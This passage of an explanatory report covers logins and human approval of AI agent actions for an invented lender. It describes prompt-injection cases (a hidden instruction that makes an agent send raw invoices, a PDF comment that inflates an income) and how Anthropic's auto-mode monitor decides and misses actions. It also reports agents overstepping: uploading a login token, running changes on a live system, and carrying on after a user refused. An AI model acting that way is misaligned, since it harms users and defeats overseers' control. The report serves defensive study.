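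FIDO's figures cover more companies but come from an interested party. In its 2025 figures, 93% of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 63% for older methods. In the 2026 edition, described in Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds*, the success rate was still 93% for passkeys but had risen to 78% for older methods. The size of the advantage evidently depends on which companies report and what they compare passkeys with.

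Evidence about staff is thinner. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025), which relies mostly on simulation, also reports a 12-week trial with 1,200 people. Passkeys and passwords both worked on the first attempt 98% of the time. Weekly help-desk tickets fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users, but the starting rate was high, at more than six tickets per person per year, so an organisation with fewer problems has less to gain. There were no account takeovers in the trial, but it covered only about 277 person-years, so the true rate could still be about 1% of staff a year (3 ÷ 277).

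Passkeys may help technical staff more. In *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), people set up a login to a remote server. With passkeys, 18 of 20 finished in time without a critical error, compared with 2 of 20 with traditional keys.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre held back from endorsing passkeys in 2025 but recommended them to the public in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *UK Cyber Agency Tells Consumers to Ditch Passwords for Phone-Based Passkey Authentication* notes that the advice doesn't cover staff logins. The lender can cite the advice when offering passkeys to applicants, but it needs NIST's rules or its own trial to justify them for officers.

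### People whom standard methods exclude

A borrower may have no smartphone, share one with a partner, or have a tremor that makes it hard to type a code before it expires. In *Usable authentication*, Clarke and Furnell (2026) reviewed the development of logins and concluded that current methods "often exclude key user groups". They count fingerprint and face checks on phones as a success, but still find accessibility barriers, inconsistent guidance and dependence on particular companies' devices. In the University of Plymouth's announcement of the work, they call for giving people a choice of methods.

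Offering a choice of login methods creates a security problem if one of them is weak, because attackers will choose that one. The lender should look for alternatives of similar strength. An officer whose fingerprints don't scan can unlock a passkey with a PIN, and one without a suitable phone can use a hardware key. The lender can't expect applicants to buy a key to check on a loan. It could keep passwords and codes for them but require a phone call before anyone changes the bank account that receives the money.

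NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for everyone who uses a face or fingerprint check. It also advises services to let several people register the same device, such as a family phone, though services may cap the number to prevent fraud.

### Lost keys and cloned voices

An attacker who can't defeat a passkey may persuade the help desk to replace it. NIST therefore wants services to encourage people to keep at least two separate ways to log in, so that they rarely need help. Someone who has lost both can use a printed recovery code, a code sent to an address on file or to a trusted contact, or a repeat of the original identity check. The service then has to notify the account's owner, who may be the first to realize that someone else is trying to recover the account.

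AI has made help desks easier to fool. Software can imitate a person's voice from a recording, so a help-desk worker who recognises the head of lending's voice on the phone may be talking to a thief. Fakes can also fool automated checks. NIST forbids logins that compare voices, and requires face checks to look for fakes such as a photograph held up to the camera. Attackers can also feed fake video into the software without using a camera.

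In testing, a face check should accept fewer than 7% of fakes. At a 7% rate, ten independent tries would have about a 52% chance of at least one success. NIST partly offsets this risk by allowing face and fingerprint checks only together with a physical device, so a thief needs the victim's phone as well as a convincing fake of their face.

The lender's help desk shouldn't treat a familiar voice or face on a call as evidence of identity. It could phone the employee back on the number in the personnel file, and ask their manager to log in with a passkey and confirm the request. It could also require engineers to appear in person. These checks would be intolerable if 200 people forgot their passwords every few months, but they're reasonable for a few lost laptops and keys.

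### Keys left in code

The lender's software also has to identify itself to the company that supplies its language model, usually with an API key, a long string that works like a password without a second factor. An engineer in a hurry may paste the key into a program to test it, then save the program where the whole team can copy it. Deleting the key from the program later doesn't remove it from earlier saved versions. Anyone who finds the key can run up the lender's bill and may be able to access documents stored in the account.

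The lender should keep such keys in a separate store that the program reads when it runs, scan its code for any left in it, and set a spending limit with the supplier. It should also replace the keys automatically. The argument against password changes doesn't apply to these keys, because a computer generates each one at random and the old key doesn't help anyone guess the new one.

### Two login policies for 200 staff

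Suppose the lender is choosing between a one-time code plus a password that staff change every three months, and a passkey with a spare hardware key and no password. Everyone works 220 days a year and logs in twice a day. The login times come from FIDO, and all the other figures are invented.

| | Password and code | Passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per login | 31.2 | 8.5 |
| Minutes per person per year logging in | 229 | 62 |
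| Resets per person per year | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Minutes of staff time per reset | 30 | 45 |
| Hours per year for all 200 staff, including resets | 913 | 238 |
| Accounts compromised per year through fake sites | 1.6 | 0 |
| Through the help desk | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Through malicious software | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All compromised accounts per year | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The fake-site figure (400 × 0.01 × 0.4) is based on three assumptions: each person visits two convincing fake login pages a year, people enter a password and code on 1% of those visits, and the attacker uses the code in time in 40% of those cases. With passwords, the help desk receives four fraudulent calls a year and believes 5% of them. With passkeys, it receives 20 because attackers have given up on fake sites, but its stricter checks let through only 0.5%.

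Passkeys save 675 hours a year, worth £16,200 at £24 an hour. Each person needs half an hour for setup and a £25 spare key, which brings the total cost to £7,400. If one compromised account in ten leads to the £300,000 loss in the lender's threat model, passkeys reduce the expected yearly loss from £60,000 to £9,000.

If the lender introduces passkeys but keeps its old help-desk procedure, 5% of the 20 calls succeed. That compromises one account a year, bringing the total to 1.2 and the expected loss to £36,000. This removes more than half of the security benefit, even though every officer uses a passkey correctly.

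The lender could also lose the time it saves by locking idle screens too soon. If it locked them after 15 minutes and officers had to log in eight times a day instead of two, the extra logins would take 623 hours a year. NIST's one-hour idle limit at level 2 is more practical, and NIST allows users to reopen an idle session with only a password or fingerprint. In the Plymouth announcement, Clarke estimates that a person may already have to prove their identity 100 times a day across all their devices.

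### Signs that a login is failing

The lender can find most of these signs in its login records and help-desk tickets, but someone has to walk round the office to find codes that people have written down.

- An account is active in two places at once. This is less likely to reveal sharing when officers have hardware keys, because an officer who lends out a key has to do without it.
- Reset calls rise after a rule change or a new device. The help desk should record what the caller was trying to do.
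- Recovery codes are on monitors or in a shared document. Writing them down is fine, since NIST expects people to keep them on paper, but they need to be somewhere private.
- Someone refuses several push requests and then accepts one. The lender should close that session immediately and ask the user about it.
- People with passkeys keep using a password instead. Their devices may be unreliable, or a fake site may be asking for the password.
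- A new passkey appears on an account soon after a call to the help desk. Someone should contact the owner on a number that was on file before the call.

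## Oversight: asking people to approve what an AI system does

A passkey can show which loan officer approved an action, but not whether the officer read the request first. Many AI agents depend on someone reading such requests. Before the agent runs a command or sends a message, the software around it pauses and shows the user the proposed action, which the user allows or refuses. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026.

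The design works well for a single request. But one programming task can produce dozens of requests, and each one interrupts the user. Since nearly all of them are harmless, people get used to approving them and stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue.

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole pieces of work, which makes the 97% look worse. These rejections show that people read plans, though not that they would spot an attack in one, because some rejections must be about taste, such as wanting a different software library.

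Many users set blanket rules to avoid most approval prompts. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said he wasn't going to read anything. Because volunteers were describing their own behaviour, the study is better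 evidence of why people stop reading requests than of how many do.

### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

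The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused 6 that it allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
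|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If people had refused the 116 commands that the check missed at the same rate as commands overall, they would have refused about 16. They refused only 6, so they were a poor backup for the check.

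People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may not have expected danger, understood the command or cared what it did.

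Anthropic was testing its own product against the human approval it wanted to replace. The testers also had no stake in the code, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder than they would at work. The gap is so large that ordinary users are unlikely to do better than the check on commands like these, but the 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to a careful engineer who sees three requests a day.

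Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task, and another AI model graded the harm.

### How the automated check decides

According to Anthropic, auto mode lets the agent read and search files without examining those actions. It also skips edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse them. It examines other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, in two stages unless a narrow rule already allows them.

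1. A model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, this stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.
2. If the first stage objects, the model considers the same action again and reasons about it at length. This reduced the false alarm rate to 0.4%.

The second stage also lets some dangerous actions through, and the whole check missed 17% of 52 recorded cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite shared history.

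The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so the agent can't use explanations to get an action approved, and a hidden instruction in a web page doesn't reach the model directly. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, are blocked even if the user agrees. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

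Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the check with artificial cases. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is only useful if they can tell what they are approving.

### Prompts that hide the effect

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt lacked the information needed to judge the request. Some reports involved both.

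Users often can't tell from a command what it will do. A user may approve a routine request to build a program without knowing that someone has planted a script in one of its software packages. The script could then read the user's private keys. Reading the approval prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because the script doesn't appear in it.

Among the reports where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a session where nothing went wrong, so these figures don't measure how often agents do damage. Zhong and colleagues didn't test people's decisions either. Their work is most useful for showing how approval can fail.

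Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks innocent, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

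The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
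| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the consequence in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor, but not whether that was allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain, because the adjusted difference could be anything from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of steps, people using the last two screens did equally badly.

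Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which would keep people alert. In an office where one request in several thousand is unsafe, a well-designed screen would probably lose much of its advantage once people stopped looking at it.

### Letting users write the rules

If people tire of deciding on each action, they could set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages.

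People in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person. People in the third group wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but after adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action. They also blocked less than the group with the model, though that difference was no longer significant under a stricter statistical test. Total time wasn't reliably lower once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

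Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the prompt. The clearest example is private data, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though "never" would have blocked two intrusions without interfering with any task. They couldn't know when they wrote the rule that no task would need private data, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice.

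Nobody knows why people who had written rules approved more at the prompt. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a company can't tell from a satisfaction survey whether its approvals work. The exercise took about 11 minutes and had no real consequences, and the result might differ for people who use their rules for a month.

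People who approved every action in this trial blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They read plain descriptions of 18 actions, seven of which they should have refused, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of technical requests. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that people do much better with a short, readable list in which problems are common.

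### When asking more makes things worse

An extra prompt seems as if it can only help, since the worst a person can do is approve something the agent would have done anyway. But it also uses attention that another decision may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this effect using 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand. The reviewer in the simulation is perfect at first and then declines:

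reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. If the system asks about all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% if it asks about only the riskiest 64%, even though some dangerous actions then run without review. Across three capacities, the best share of actions to ask about was between 64% and 72%.

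Turan's result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, not from a study of people. Anthropic's testers started at a catch rate of 17%, not 100%, so the simulation's catch rates are far too optimistic. Asking about only the riskiest actions still works better with the lower figures. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and the riskiest 30 include 80% of the dangerous ones. Assume also that people's catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts and then stays there. Asking about all 100 actions catches about 8% of the dangerous ones, and asking about only the riskiest 30 catches about 11%.

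Both results are terrible, so asking less isn't enough. The remaining requests also have to be ones that people can judge.

### Asking less and asking better

Designers can remove some prompts entirely, which is easier than improving them. An agent that has no permission to delete files never needs to ask about deleting one, and isolation removes many other prompts in the same way. Making an agent's changes reversible also reduces the need for prompts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only before access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

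That system covers only files. Nobody can take back an email once it is sent, but a company can hold it for ten minutes first. Yan suggests a similar countdown for actions that users can reverse.

Ordinary code can then decide the clear cases. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that traced where each file came from and blocked any action that broke the user's instruction. For one agent, the share of attacks that caused unauthorised effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the share of 120 harmless tasks completed fell from 86.7% to 83.3%. The program needs full records of what the agent has done. With incomplete records, it blocked so many actions that only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed.

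Many of the remaining decisions are easier to judge together. An officer can judge a plan to "ask these 12 applicants for a missing payslip" more easily than 12 separate emails. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. The agent still has to be checked against its plan, and code is well suited to this. If the officer approved 12 emails to 12 known addresses, a program can block a thirteenth.

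When a decision still reaches a person, the screen should show what the action will do and whether anyone can undo it. Salerno and colleagues recommend stronger warnings for irreversible actions. They also want users to be able to refuse a whole approach, not just a single action. One person they interviewed refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or just another way to do what he had forbidden.

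After all this, people should have only a few decisions left, and those should be important enough to deserve several minutes each.

### The case against leaving approval to a model

An automated check like auto mode could take over most of the decisions that code can't settle. But Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved, because a check has to compare an action with what the user wants, and users rarely say exactly what they want. For example, "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may change the database. Sometimes only the user knows the missing fact, so a better model wouldn't help. Anthropic's account of its misses, in which the model assumed consent that the user hadn't given, supports this argument.

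They also point out that an attacker may be able to manipulate the checking model, as with prompt injection detectors. Auto mode reduces this risk by not showing the checking model what the agent has read. Even so, a gap in an automated check affects every customer, so an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly, whereas one tired reviewer's mistake doesn't make all the others miss the same thing.

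Wang and colleagues also argued from industry practice, since none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model to work out what the user intended. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for many of its customers. Their other arguments show that a person has information the model lacks, but a person who approves 97% of prompts may not be using that information.

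The loss of skill is a more serious problem. Mitchell and colleagues apply the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in. If the lender's officers read only the language model's summaries for two years, they may no longer recognise a forged payslip when the model misses one.

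One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often several steps ahead. The difference is real, but much of the evidence they cite for lost skill comes from other uses of AI or from people's own reports. Nobody has followed agent supervisors for years to measure how much skill they lose.

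They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write requests that read smoothly. This is speculative, but a developer can easily avoid it by not treating every click on "allow" as positive feedback.

Handing approval to a model also makes it harder to say who is accountable. If the model lets the lender's agent send a loan file to a stranger, no officer decided to send it, and the applicant can't get a useful explanation from the model. Putting an officer's name on every approval isn't much better if the officer approves 50 a day, because the lender can then blame someone who had little chance of catching the mistake. Accountability means more when a manager answers for the rules and the choice of check, and officers answer only for decisions they had the time and information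 to make.

A model backed by code now looks like a better reviewer than a person for frequent, low-stakes decisions. No study here compares this automated check on rare, serious decisions with a careful expert who has all the facts and enough time. Until one does, using both for those decisions is sensible.

### A daily budget for the lender's officers

Suppose the lender has ten loan officers, and its agent handles 60 applications a day and takes eight actions on each, or 480 in total. If every action needed approval, each officer would see 48 prompts a day. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands after about that many prompts. At 16.3 seconds each, the prompts would take the team over two hours a day, and most of that time would be wasted.

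The lender could instead limit each officer to ten decisions a day, including decisions about the loans themselves. The number of actions in each row is invented.

| Action | Times a day | Who decides | Officers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the applicant's file or add a note | 330 | Nobody; the agent can reach only that file, and staff can remove a note | 0 |
| Send a standard email to the address on file | 120 | Code compares the wording and the address | 0 |
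| Send an email in the agent's own words | 19 | An automated check; an officer sees the ones it blocks | 2 |
| Pass on an applicant's request to change an address | 10 | An officer, after phoning the applicant | 10 |
| Permanently delete a file | 1 | Two people | 2 |
| Total for the agent | 480 | | 14 |

The document filter stops about three documents a day, and the officers decide 60 loans. That makes 77 decisions, or about eight per officer, and leaves room for 23 more on busy days and in tests.

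The address screen could read: "The sender of this letter has asked us to send all post to a new address. The letter came from an email account we haven't seen before. We can restore the old address, but we can't recall post already sent." Beside this text, the officer would see the original letter and the phone number that was on file before it arrived. The agent still can't change an address itself, so a separate program makes the change after the officer approves it.

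An officer who refuses a request should have two buttons, one for "not this action" and one for "stop trying to do this". The second would remove the agent's access to that file until a person restores it. When the day's budget runs out, further requests should wait until morning, because letting them through automatically would give an attacker a reason to send many of them. If the budget runs out every week, the head of lending should narrow the agent's work or hire another officer.

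No study supports ten as the right number, so the lender has to test it. It can plant errors, as it does with doctored payslips and as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Each officer could get one a week, such as a request from the wrong person to change an address, and the software would block it from affecting a real applicant. That would provide about 40 tests a month across the team. If officers catch 36 in the first month and 28 in the third, the lender should reduce the budget or improve the screen. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. The lender should therefore tell officers that the tests exist and keep the results out of their appraisals. Otherwise, officers will put their effort into spotting the tests.

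They also recommend that nobody approve work they benefit from. An officer with a sales target shouldn't release a stopped document for their own applicant, so the lender should send it to a colleague.

To keep their skills, officers could spend one day a month reading applications without the language model's summaries. At six applications each and ten extra minutes per application, this would take the team ten hours a month, or £240 at £24 an hour. A forged payslip costs the lender £6,000, so the practice would pay for itself if it helped officers catch one more forgery every two years.

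## Recording failures so that they can be used

The invented lender's planted errors show how often its officers miss a bad request, but they can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to plant. To find such problems, the lender needs records of what goes wrong. An incident is an event in which harm occurred, such as paying out a loan on forged proof of income. In a near miss, someone narrowly avoids the harm, perhaps by noticing the forgery just before payment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a former engineer's account that still works.

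Near misses often have the same causes as incidents but do much less harm, so they are useful to learn from. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for doing so.

### From a failure to a test

The lender could handle each failure like this:

1. Save the versions of every model, filter and set of instructions, the inputs and outputs, the system's permissions, and who approved what. The supplier may retire a model version, so the lender should keep the full prompt and reply in case it can't run them again.
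2. Open one record for the event, however many people report it. A clerk's note, an officer's email and an applicant's complaint may all be about the same loan.
3. Use the same form for near misses, and mark them as such.
4. Look for a cause at every point where something could have stopped the event, and mark each cause as known or suspected. "The officer made a mistake" is a poor place to stop, because it doesn't explain why the mistake was easy to make.
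5. Remove one detail at a time for as long as the failure still happens, and replace personal details with invented ones. What remains is a small case that anyone on the team can repeat.
6. Turn that case into a regression test, which every later version must pass.
7. Correct the threat model.
8. Decide who else needs to know. Legal deadlines may start when the organisation learns of the event, so someone should check them on the first day.

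Software can save versions and inputs automatically, but it doesn't detect every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite data from generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### One complete record

Everything in this record is invented.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type | 2026-041, near miss | Software; clerk |
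| Time | Friday 9 October 2026, 16:10; noticed at 16:35 | Software |
| What happened | The language model reported an income of £9,000 from a payslip showing £2,400. An officer approved an £8,000 loan. A clerk setting up the payment saw a much smaller salary on the bank statement. | Clerk |
| Harm | None; the clerk stopped the payment | Clerk |
| Versions | Language model release of 1 October; standing instructions 27; document filter 3.2; scoring model 14 | Software |
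| Inputs and outputs | Application, payslip, bank statement, full prompt and reply, all in the restricted store, with hashes | Software |
| Permissions | The language model could read the documents and return an income; it had no tools | Software |
| Approvals | One officer, after 12 seconds, as the 14th decision of the day | Software |
| Reports of the event | Clerk's note; officer's email | Software |
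| Known causes | The payslip file had an instruction in a PDF comment. The filter reads only the text on the page, but the program that builds the prompt also extracts comments. | Engineer |
| Suspected cause | The head of lending had lifted the limit of ten decisions a day to clear a backlog | Head of risk |
| Repeatable case | An invented payslip with the same comment; wrong income in 3 of 10 runs | Engineer |
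| Fix and test | The filter now reads the same text as the language model; regression test 41 | Engineer |
| Threat model | Payslip row raised from 12 successes a year to 16 | Head of risk |
| People told | Fraud manager; the filter's maker; the language model's supplier. No duty to tell an AI regulator | Compliance manager |
| Owner and next check | Head of risk, 9 November | Head of risk |

The head of lending owns the payslip row in the threat model but shouldn't own this record, because one suspected cause is their own decision.

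This was a near miss, but investigating it showed the engineer where to look for incidents. The engineer searched the past year's documents and found four loans that the lender had paid out after the same trick. Each gets its own record, linked to this one. At £6,000 each, they raise the expected yearly loss to doctored payslips from £72,000 to £96,000.

The regression test has to run more than once because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the failure happens in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of passing without any fix. Ten runs would all pass only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

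The test should also include variations, such as different wording or an instruction in the file's title. Otherwise an engineer could pass it by blocking one sentence. It also needs a harmless payslip with an ordinary comment, such as "corrected copy", to check for false alarms.

### What 52 failures can show

Anthropic built a test set from its own failures. Its internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes one case where an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster and another where an agent tried to run database changes on a live system. Anthropic tested auto mode's check on 52 overeager actions, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

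The check missed 17% of them, or about 9. A different set of 52 actions would probably have given a somewhat different figure. One common way to show this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 9 misses in 52 cases, the interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. If Anthropic had 520 cases and the same share of misses, the interval would be about 14% to 21%.

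The set is large enough to make a true miss rate of 5% implausible, but too small to distinguish one miss in ten from one in four. The nine misses can still be a good basis for deciding what to fix, because most of those Anthropic examined involved a mistake about what the user had agreed to.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and if the check is also more likely to miss those actions, its true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

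### Why tuning on the test flatters the system

Anthropic also tuned the first stage of the check to catch more of these same actions, and used them when deciding what information the check should see. This probably makes the 17% figure somewhat too favourable, because choosing the version that does best on one set partly selects for luck.

Suppose a team tries 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 20%, and their results are independent. There is about a 53% chance that at least one version will miss five or fewer of the 52 cases. The team would then report a miss rate below 10% for a version that is no better than the others. Real versions tend to fail on the same hard cases, so the effect is usually smaller.

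MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The tracker uses language models to label public incident records, and the researchers compared those labels with ones two experts had agreed on for 10 incidents. Where the models did badly, they revised the instructions and tested the models again on the same 10 incidents. They plan to set aside other incidents for later checks.

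Regression tests can't measure a miss rate either, because engineers change the system until it passes. If the lender's system passes all 40 of its tests, 40 old failures haven't come back, but new ones may still be common. Engineers have to see a real failure to fix it, but someone else can write new variations of each failure and withhold them from the engineers until a version is finished.

### The public collections

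An organisation with few failures of its own can look at those of others. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two best-known public incident databases, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer one for AI agents.

| Collection | What it counts | How entries get in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
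| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | People submit reports, and human editors group them | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, where AI led to certain harms; hazards, where it plausibly could | Language models sort groups of news articles | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's incidents | Language models label them by cause, type of harm and severity | No incidents of its own |
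| Agent Incident Registry | Events involving AI agents, including attacks that researchers only demonstrated | The researchers search 17 kinds of source, and a person checks each entry | 487 records |

The sixfold difference in entries between the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database overstates how many more incidents the monitor covers. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count a story about the same event a week later as a second incident. It also picks up general articles about a problem. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in 2025 involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

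The AI Incident Database also has more reports than incidents. In May it had about four reports for every incident, based on the number of reports its founder, Sean McGregor (2026), gave in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Even careful editors can't always tell where one incident ends. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident or as one per family.

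The labels are also uncertain. Before any discussion, MIT's two experts reached only "fair" agreement on how severe the harms were, so a chart of severe incidents depends partly on which person or model rated them.

The Agent Incident Registry separates real harm from demonstrations. Only 184 of its 487 records (38%) involved real harm, including just 5 of the 285 that came from researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

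### Why the counts don't give a rate

A database shows how many events somebody recorded, which depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful events per use × share that someone records

A rise in the number of reported failures can have several causes. Aviation has the same problem. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports and merges those about the same event. But Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that the reports can't be used to work out how often such events happen overall or to establish a stable trend. More reports about a runway could mean that it has become more dangerous, that more planes use it, or that pilots have become more willing to report.

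The count and the risk can even move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 entries on chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then estimated how many US chatbot conversations involved someone seeking support about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
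|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose, but each conversation became less likely to go badly. These are rough estimates, made by applying ChatGPT's figures to other chatbots. In the researchers' model, there was only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell.

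The lender knows that it receives 12,000 documents a year, so it can calculate failure rates, which can't be done from a public database. It can also estimate how many failures go unreported. If its staff report 70% of the planted errors and 14 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors (14 ÷ 0.7), provided the real errors were as easy to notice as the planted ones.

Public collections are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a test misses. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every InjecAgent test involved an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records had no attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm. The lender's tests should therefore include honest payslips that the language model might misread, as well as doctored ones.

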